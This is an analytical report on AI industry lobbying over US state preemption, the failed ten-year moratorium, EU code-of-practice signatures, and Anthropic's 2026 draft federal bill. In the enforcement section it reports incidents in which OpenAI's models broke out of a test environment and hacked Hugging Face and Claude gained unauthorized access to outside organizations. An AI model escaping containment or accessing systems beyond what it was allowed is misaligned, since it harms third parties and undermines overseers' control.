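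OpenAI also argued that state safety laws help China, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same would be true of a federal safety law, so this is an argument against binding rules in general.

Google attached no conditions to preemption. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* also quotes Google as writing that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Anthropic had told California nearly the opposite in 2024, when it wanted developers with poor safety protocols to share liability for catastrophic misuse. A federal law on Google's terms could have removed both the state rules and much of the liability that might have made up for their absence.

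Anthropic sent its reply on March 6, a week before OpenAI and Google. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that worked with companies on testing models, and to tighten export controls on AI chips. It wrote that developers "should be required to test their systems" if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but that the government first needed the ability to gather such evidence. It suggested only that officials find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about their testing and security, a weaker step on disclosure than the California law it endorsed six months later.

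Anthropic may have tailored its filing to its audience. Vice President JD Vance had recently dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Platformer found the word "safety" in the filing only as part of the institute's name. The columnist, who disclosed having a partner at Anthropic, compared the company's appeals to national security to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. If Anthropic avoided the word because it expected an unsympathetic reader, it may have avoided defending state laws for the same reason, so we can infer little from its silence on preemption. Microsoft was also silent on preemption, and by June a lobbyist working partly for it was pushing for the moratorium.

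### The moratorium in Congress

The idea of a moratorium seems to date from a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon help fund, according to Obsolete. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force suggested combining preemption with a strong federal standard. Jay Obernolte, a co-chair, said two months later that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

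The House soon voted to do that, passing a budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium. Obernolte was among the moratorium's main supporters. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, dates the House vote to May 22 and calls the proposal "unprecedented". Congress had overridden state laws before, for example on trucking and food labels, but had replaced them with national rules.

The Senate was considering the bill under a procedure that required only a simple majority but limited the bill to budget matters. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. After two rulings by the Senate's parliamentarian, the text applied only to states that accepted part of a new $500 million fund. A state that took the money and kept enforcing its AI laws would have risked its share of the whole $42.5 billion broadband program.

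This version would have given frontier labs little protection from state laws, because the states under the most pressure to accept the new money were mostly those least likely to regulate AI developers. Obsolete compared Montana and New York, which were due to receive similar amounts from the program, equal to 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. New York, whose legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, could have refused the new money much more easily than Montana and kept its law.

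Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had asked her party's leader to drop the moratorium, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and tried to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and images. But exempt laws still could not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase that would have invited lawsuits. TechNet applauded the agreement and described it as a pause on state laws about "AI model development", though the moratorium covered far more.

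The compromise failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) mentions heavy media scrutiny and opposition from both parties. Critics had included 40 state attorneys general. But the margin exaggerates senators' opposition to the idea. A few days earlier, Obsolete had named only five Republican senators with objections or concerns, so many of the 99 had probably given up on a provision that was going to lose anyway.

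### Lobbying through other organizations

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 other business associations told Senate leaders on June 9 that they "strongly support" the ten-year moratorium. The signatories included the Meat Institute and the Independent Petroleum Association of America, but no AI company. They argued that a patchwork of state laws would hit small businesses hardest. This is a weak objection to frontier safety laws, which put their main duties on a few very large developers, though it may be true of other laws, such as those on the use of AI in hiring.

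Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for the moratorium through INCOMPAS, a trade group for internet and communications companies. Obsolete cited a Financial Times report on a lobbyist's efforts for the four companies. Amazon and Microsoft had not asked for preemption in their own filings three months earlier. Meta has also given tens of millions of dollars to American Edge, an advocacy group that told reporters it was buying advertisements in support of the moratorium.

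Explaining the indirect approach, an unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that the large technology companies all wanted it but feared that asking for such sweeping deregulation would look greedy. This is one person's account, and it can't be right about the whole industry, because Anthropic was lobbying against the moratorium. But it fits the contrast between what Amazon and Microsoft wrote in March and what their lobbyist sought in June.

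OpenAI's position was less clear. Lehane, its chief lobbyist, supported preemption in a LinkedIn post, and Altman said on a podcast that a patchwork of state laws "would probably be a real mess". Altman still wanted some regulation, ideally adaptable rules aimed at dangerous capabilities, but he doubted that policymakers could keep up with the technology. Neither quite endorsed a ten-year freeze with no federal rules. OpenAI's March proposal was narrower than the freeze, but it would have overridden the state laws on frontier safety.

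The patchwork argument was also weaker than its supporters implied by citing bill counts. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in the states, and the Chamber's letter counted more than 1,000, but those totals covered bills on every AI subject, whether or not they had any chance of passing. Obsolete asked the moratorium's supporters for examples of state rules that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI but gave no example of a direct conflict. Differing definitions do raise legal costs, but the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety have turned out to be nearly identical.

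xAI does not feature in these accounts of the lobbying. A consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents said that people were trying to get Musk to weigh in, but that his involvement could help either side.

### Amodei's alternative

By May, Anthropic was lobbying against the provision, according to Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. The article predicted that the lobbying would make little difference and said it put Anthropic at odds with an administration that most technology companies were courting.

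Amodei made the argument in a New York Times op-ed on June 5. He sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Edwards 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off*). He warned that the moratorium would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". According to The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*, he wanted a federal transparency standard instead.

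The op-ed was useful to the moratorium's opponents because it let them quote an AI company's chief executive against a measure meant to help AI companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* does so.

Amodei objected to a freeze on state laws "without a clear plan for a federal response", which left room for preemption if Congress passed a good enough law. Anthropic made that condition explicit in June 2026 by asking Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting* (2026).

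The lobbying in Congress is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than the op-ed because it came first and was less visible, though Anthropic may have expected it to leak. The company also took a political risk by opposing something Republican leaders wanted.

Anthropic defended the states' power to regulate AI in the same month that Jack Clark criticized how New York was using that power, so it was not simply protecting a state law that it liked.

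The regulatory-advantage explanation fits Amodei's alternative, a transparency standard, better than it fits his opposition to the moratorium. The standard would have required little that Anthropic was not already doing, and might have cost some rivals more. But the moratorium would have spared Anthropic ten years of unknown state laws on every AI subject, so to oppose it for competitive reasons, Anthropic would have had to expect those laws to burden its rivals considerably more than itself. That is possible, since Google, Meta and OpenAI sell or run mass-market products, which tend to attract more consumer protection laws than business software does. But it is a more speculative calculation than backing a bill whose costs the company could already estimate.

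### The revival of the moratorium

The companies resumed their campaign within weeks of the Senate vote. On August 21, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. By then, five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI-related laws. On October 27, TechNet (2025) again asked the White House for a moratorium on state laws on frontier model development.

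The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, was also considering the issue. INCOMPAS and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce submitted comments in November. The California Attorney General's Office replied that the commission should let Congress decide first whether federal law should preempt state AI regulation. The office also warned that the approach under consideration could even stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of AI-generated errors.

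Congress then declined to include a similar moratorium in the annual defense bill, according to Ropes & Gray. In December, President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws instead. The order relied on lawsuits and, like Cruz's version of the moratorium, on the threat of withholding federal money. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March filing that preemption itself "will require an act of Congress". SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks after the order.

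### Anthropic's trade groups

Anthropic was a member of the trade group TechNet in June. Seven weeks after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, TechNet repeated its request for a moratorium, asking the White House to freeze state laws of that kind.

The two positions were closer than they first appear. TechNet's moratorium would have left states some room to regulate high-risk consumer uses of AI, and it would have ended once the country had national standards. Anthropic also wanted a national standard, but it wanted states to remain free to act until one was in place. Congress still has not passed a frontier safety law, so under TechNet's moratorium the labs would so far have had no binding American rules on frontier safety.

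Amodei's op-ed and Anthropic's lobbying amounted to open disagreement with TechNet's policy, whether or not Anthropic ever disowned the filings by name. TechNet files on behalf of the whole group, and its filings do not record dissent, so they would not show any internal objection from Anthropic.

Anthropic had ordinary business reasons to belong to TechNet. In its March filing, the group also asked for faster permits for power lines and new sources of energy, which Anthropic wanted too. TechNet proposed that federal contracts favor companies that had signed agreements with the government on outside testing for national security risks. It wrote that such incentives would "create a competitive advantage" for companies that prioritized testing and transparency. Anthropic and OpenAI both had agreements with the AI Safety Institute. The trade group's proposal is one of the plainest requests in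 these filings for a policy that would favor some labs over others.

OpenAI may have had more influence than Anthropic over what TechNet wrote about state laws. TechNet proposed that companies share "learnings and access, where appropriate" with the government in exchange for preemption. Two days later, OpenAI described the same exchange in the same five words. Most likely, one had seen the other's draft or both had worked from a shared draft.

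In September 2026, Anthropic quit a trade group over policy. The group, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), includes Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that ITI had urged Congress to remove three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment from the defense bill. Anthropic supported all three. Anthropic had already called for stricter export controls in its March 2025 filing. The controls would also help it commercially by slowing its Chinese competitors.

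Anthropic's break with ITI makes its membership in TechNet harder to excuse as unavoidable for a technology company. Anthropic was still a member three months after TechNet first asked for a moratorium. That request was a single sentence in a long filing and arguably not worth quitting over, whereas ITI was trying to block specific bills that were close to passing. But TechNet also applauded the Cruz–Blackburn compromise while the Senate was considering it. Most likely, Anthropic cared enough about the moratorium to fight it in its own name, but not enough to give up the benefits of belonging to TechNet.

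### How much the filings reveal

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen pointed to agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. The moratorium fits this description well, since it went from a think tank's blog to a House-passed bill in about a year. However, the interviews record what a small group of experts believed and do not measure how much influence companies had.

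Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture usually worry about strict rules that shut out competitors. These experts' main worry was different, and the companies that asked for preemption in 2025 fit it much more closely.

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected public comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI, including some that NITRD had posted. They removed short comments, form letters and attachments, which left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract every source the comments cited, and compared businesses with trade groups, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and individuals.

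One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can check. The study found little sign of this in public comments. Among comments of the same length, those from trade groups had about 1.7 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from universities had 2.4 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade groups cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses and government sources at more than twice the rate, but they did not cite significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor, in which companies make informal arguments and their trade groups put the case in legal terms.

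The 2025 filings follow much the same pattern. OpenAI cited a news story for its count of 781 state bills. TechNet's October filing covers federal rules on medical software, truck drivers' hours and lending, often citing the exact regulation. An official who read only OpenAI's letter would see a broad argument about China and innovation, and might miss how much detailed legal work its trade group was doing.

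In the study, just 38 organizations accounted for 55 percent of commenters' citations of their own work. They included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. The researchers suggest at one point that businesses cite their own research most often, but their statistical tests found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters. If a few organizations are trying to influence officials with their own research, knowing which commenters are businesses does little to identify them.

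Tran and colleagues did not record which policies the comments supported or whether officials followed them. Counting citations also can't show who helped write a comment, and it would miss the wording that OpenAI and TechNet shared, because neither cited the other.

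## Signatures on the European code of practice

On July 10, 2025, nine days after the US Senate dropped the moratorium, the European Commission published its code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it, although OpenAI and Google had asked the US federal government in March to override state laws on frontier models. xAI signed one of the code's three chapters, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic therefore acted the same way in Europe as its two largest rivals, mainly because the code was attached to a law that already bound all of them.

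### The law behind the code

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Anyone who sells such a model in Europe must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

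Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include societal harms as well as catastrophes. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from the think tank European Policy Centre, says that the Act gives little detail on how to do all this and that European standards bodies may need up to three years to write technical standards. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code to fill the gap. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted 40 measures in it. The transparency chapter is built around a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter covers, among other things, how companies respect "do not copy" notices when they collect material from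 the web. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and calls for a safety framework, a report on each new model, outside evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity.

Signing adds no legal duties, but it makes compliance with the existing ones easier to prove. The Commission checks whether a signatory is following the code instead of asking it to justify its own methods. The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith.

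A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its measures and explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how it operates. A company can sign only some chapters, and can withdraw its signature at any time.

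### Five companies' decisions

OpenAI announced that it intended to sign the code if the EU's member states approved the text, and it later described itself as the first US company to sign. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is largely a business pitch. In it, the company calls EU countries some of its top markets, proposes data centers, school programs and start-up funds, and complains that regulation has too often had "the limelight" in Europe. It also presents the code as reinforcing its existing practices, such as publishing its safety framework and test results.

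Anthropic gave more space to catastrophic risk. It wrote that the code advanced "transparency, safety and accountability", and that the required frameworks would build on its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also predicted large economic benefits for Europe and asked for rules that could change with the technology. Both companies implied that the code resembled their existing practice, so neither can have expected the safety chapter to be very burdensome.

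Google signed with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final version was better than the first but worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It declared that it "supports AI safety" but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

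Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his complaint that the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". City AM's *Meta* reported his prediction that the code would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and hurt European companies that build on it. Kaplan had some European support; according to TipRanks, his post cited a letter in which 44 large businesses, including Siemens and Airbus, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

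None of the five has changed its position since. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories on August 1, 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI for its one chapter. At least one small company, Accexible, is no longer listed, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain, and Meta is still absent.

### What companies asked for during drafting

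Companies decided whether to sign the code when they could no longer change its text, so their requests during the drafting, from September 2024 to July 2025, are better evidence of what they wanted.

In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers. It reported that nearly 400 organizations took part in the drafting, but only companies that develop models could attend a series of workshops with the experts in charge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were reportedly invited. The other 350 or so organizations had to submit questions in advance for others to vote on, and insiders said they never received minutes of the companies' workshops.

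Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both accounts can be true, because the developers were outnumbered in the general meetings but had better access outside them. There is also a decent case for the workshops, because the developers knew most about whether a proposed test was feasible. But their greater knowledge is a reason to publish the minutes, so that others can check what the developers told the experts.

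The investigators found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk for companies to consider. The next draft made that change. The two companies also objected to having to prove that they complied with copyright law.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, went into more detail on safety. It proposed that the code encourage outside evaluation but not require it, and that it encourage evaluation before a model's release only if the model posed additional risks and the company lacked the expertise to assess them but could find a qualified evaluator. The paper argued that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, that the science of testing was young, and that few outsiders were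 good at it.

| Subject | Who asked | Request | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Industry paper | Make it optional | Required, except for models similar to ones already considered safe and companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Early assessment of each model, due four weeks after a company notifies the Commission of it | Industry paper | Remove it | Removed |
| Harmful manipulation | Industry paper | Make it an optional consideration | Still a risk that developers must address |
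| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Google and Microsoft | Make it an optional risk | Not listed by name, but companies must consider threats to fundamental rights |
| Copyright | Google and Microsoft | No duty to prove compliance | Companies must show compliance, but the rules mostly cover material collected by web crawling |

The code's exceptions to outside evaluation match two of the industry paper's three conditions. The omission of the third matters most for frontier labs, because it means a lab with plenty of its own experts still needs an outside evaluator. In March 2025, the human rights group WITNESS and other organizations complained that the third draft retreated from requiring outside evaluation by default. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later welcomed the final code because it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves than the previous draft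 had.

The final code also left out whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained. The Commission has since set up its own channel for people working with AI developers to report violations.

None of this proves that lobbying caused the changes, and Dawn reported that EU officials denied that industry pressure had watered down the code. The experts might have dropped the early assessments because they found the industry's argument convincing. Many of the assessments would have been due before the company finished training the model, so they would have had to rely heavily on forecasts.

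However, the companies had unusual leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complain that some in the EU judged the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it. That gave each company a reason to withhold its signature until the text improved. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works on AI policy at The Future Society, a nonprofit. They also report that the Commission gave a few leading American companies exclusive access to a late version.

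These accounts do not show whether Anthropic defended outside evaluation in Brussels, kept quiet, or agreed with the industry paper. The investigation places Anthropic in the companies' workshops, but the lobbying papers it quotes are from Meta, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's later support for the stricter Massachusetts proposal suggests that it was at least willing to accept more than the code requires.

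### How much a signature reveals

A lab has the same duties under the AI Act whether or not it signs the European code, but it can avoid an American bill's duties entirely by helping to defeat the bill. Suppose complying through the code would cost a lab $10 million and proving compliance another way would cost $13 million. Signing would save the lab $3 million even if it considered the Act pointless. If an American bill would also cost it $10 million, the bill's failure would save it the full $10 million. A lab could therefore sign the code and lobby against a California bill without changing its opinion of regulation.

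The think tank interface likewise judged that signing the code would be the practical choice for most developers, because companies that did not sign would face extra scrutiny. Amazon and Microsoft also signed, only weeks after reports that a lobbyist was pushing for the moratorium on their behalf. A company could evidently sign the code and still want to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws.

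A signature could also be useful in the United States. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed the code as complying with state rules. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that an American court might see a failure to implement the code as a lack of reasonable care, which would increase a company's liability after an accident. They cite no court ruling that establishes this, and a company that took equally good precautions without signing would have a strong defense.

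The signatures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore very weak evidence of belief. They are not much better evidence of an attempt to burden rivals, since the Act applied to rivals whether or not anyone signed. Commercial positioning explains them somewhat better, since European governments and businesses were potential customers and OpenAI's announcement addressed them directly. But saving money on compliance would have been reason enough for all three to sign.

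Anthropic not only signed the code but also praised the Act, writing that the two, "if thoughtfully implemented", would help Europe benefit from AI. Yet the Act lets officials intervene before a model has harmed anyone, and Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was that it did the same. The company may have changed its mind, or trusted the Commission more than a new Californian agency. More likely, it saw little point in attacking a law it would have to obey anyway.

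Meta's refusal is more informative because it meant accepting a harder route to compliance and the prospect of more scrutiny. Meta had also threatened to refuse in February 2025, five months before the final text, so its objections went beyond the details that Kaplan had "carefully reviewed" in July. Those objections may still have been informed, since Meta had already written a lobbying paper criticizing the second draft.

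Copyright could partly explain Meta's refusal to sign. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that Meta had trained Llama 3 on a database of pirated books. But Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later. Either it objected to that chapter too, or it wanted to make a political point by refusing. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that American companies refused in order to show support for the Trump administration. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Meta had also complained before about rules for models with public weights, which suggests another motive. Neither motive is evidence of whether Meta's executives believed in catastrophic risk.

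xAI's choice is the only one of the five that separates safety from the rest. It fits Musk's record of supporting rules on catastrophic risk while disliking most other regulation. It also fits a simple comparison of costs. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) considered the transparency and safety chapters easy to comply with and copyright the difficult part, and a campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing" compared with the resistance on copyright.

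If complying with the transparency chapter was as easy as Bruegel thought, the effort of complying does not explain why xAI also rejected that chapter. xAI may have wanted to keep information about its models from competitors. Google shared that concern but signed anyway. xAI still has to satisfy the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, require access to a model for testing, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

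Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). At Anthropic's annualized revenue in May, $47 billion, 3 percent would be about $1.4 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. The Commission can also send independent experts to evaluate a model, under procedural rules that took effect on August 10 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

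The year in which signatories were guaranteed to be treated as acting in good faith ended on August 2. They keep the simpler route to compliance, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could also expect smaller fines. The change was potentially bigger for Meta, and for xAI on the two chapters it rejected, because officials can now compel a company to hand over information that they could previously only request. But the Commission still calls informal talks its "first tool of choice", and its capacity is limited. Only 40 of the 140 staff in its AI Office, which enforces these rules, work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández.

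OpenAI and Anthropic, the first companies publicly linked to enforcement, have both signed the whole code. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), summarizing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

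Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, though a Commission spokesperson stressed that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic may have been more open with the regulator than OpenAI, but it still received a formal request.

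It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. Stanciuc reports that officials might instead treat them as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, though some lawyers doubt this would succeed. Torchio and Goodger had warned in September 2025 that the code has a related weakness, because it requires a full report on a model only when the company releases it. They wanted companies to share interim reports earlier, because regulators might otherwise learn of a dangerous capability too late.

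## The federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026

In August 2026, European officials gained the power to order a dangerous model off the market. Soon afterward, Anthropic was privately showing congressional offices a draft bill that would require the US government to persuade a federal judge before it could do the same. Politico published the draft on October 16, and AI safety advocates criticized it for days.

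Anthropic's letters about SB 1047 and SB 53 responded to text that legislators had written. In 2026 it drafted the bill itself, so what it left out is as informative as what it asked for. The draft still isn't a full account of what Anthropic wanted, because anyone who writes a bill has to consider what legislators might pass.

### From a framework to a bill

The draft developed from the Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals that Anthropic released in mid-2026. In June, Anthropic also urged Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). At the time, President Trump was asking Congress to override state AI rules.

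In a post on X on December 7, Amodei wrote that some congressional offices had asked to see the framework in legislative language. He said he told his team to write it because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious and not just using the framework to look good in public. The Chinese news article *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (凤凰网, 2026) reproduces the post in translation.

He also played down the draft, saying it was not a complete plan or even an opening position for negotiations over a 2027 law. He had not read it, because it was not a major effort to pass a bill. By contrast, he had spent hours a day for several weeks on the text of SB 1047 and had written most of Anthropic's letter to the legislature.

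In October, however, an Anthropic spokesperson had called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That is better evidence of how the company regarded the draft while it was circulating than Amodei's later comments, which responded to seven weeks of criticism. But if Amodei really hadn't read it, the draft mainly shows what Anthropic's policy staff were willing to propose, and is weaker evidence of his own beliefs than his SB 1047 letters.

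### How the draft would work

The process would start with independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab and its frontier models. The labs could pay the evaluators, provided the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". That would stop a lab from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but a lab that disliked a report could still hire a different evaluator next time.

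Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft, unlike the Massachusetts proposal, sets no standards for evaluators' qualifications and would let evaluators certify themselves.

An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. An evaluator who found such a risk in the first week of a six-week assessment might therefore not have to report it for another five weeks.

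To block the model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The petition could succeed only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

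The word "imminent" could exclude some of the worst risks. Suppose an evaluator thought a model had a 10 percent chance of helping someone make a biological weapon within three years, and that the weapon would kill a million people. The expected death toll would be 100,000, but the developer's lawyers could argue that the risk was not imminent.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would cause "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft never tells the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove the risk. But the judge would have to consider the developer's losses even after Commerce had proved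 an imminent risk to more than 50 lives.

No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would not override child safety or civil rights laws.

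### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

The main alternative was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan developed from their June draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft as a 269-page text that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

The June draft placed its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to publish a safety framework, publish a safety report before deploying each new frontier model, and report accidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would also license the developers' auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The audit requirement built on the one Illinois legislators had just approved, according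 to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

LawAI called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but did not think Congress should pass it unchanged. It wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers. Anthropic's draft would override more state laws than the June draft and give federal officials weaker powers.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
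|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Must meet licensing requirements and standards |
| State frontier safety laws | Overrides them | Overrides them |
| Child safety laws | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| State action to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Forbids it | Does not forbid it |
| Company security | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |
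| Models escaping containment | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |
| Risks from AI automating AI research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |

This comparison is based on Hashim's, which found Anthropic's draft much weaker overall but said it made meaningful improvements in the last three areas. Obernolte and Trahan released their text before the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic wrote its draft with those failures in mind.

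These stronger provisions are evidence against the idea that Anthropic was only trying to reduce its own obligations. It had just had a containment failure, so new containment duties could easily have embarrassed it. But the provisions' practical value would depend heavily on who checked compliance, and under the draft that might be an evaluator with no proven qualifications.

The draft's rules were also hard to update. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so with state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier arguments. In 2024 Anthropic told California that the law should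 adapt as the science did, and in 2025 it suggested that regulators should be able to update the rules under SB 53.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Calvin wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim feared that passing such a weak law would use up a rare chance to pass a strong one.

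Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the weekend after the leak. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced and answered much of the reply in a critical commentary, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He wrote that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also pointed out that the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability, which lets people sue a company for harm caused by its carelessness.

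He cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as fields in which federal law already overrides state law. Both examples help his critics, because Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws without giving any federal agency authority comparable to what regulators have in those fields. A federal commission licenses nuclear reactors before they operate, and the Food and Drug Administration approves most high-risk devices before companies can sell them. Both agencies can also write new rules.

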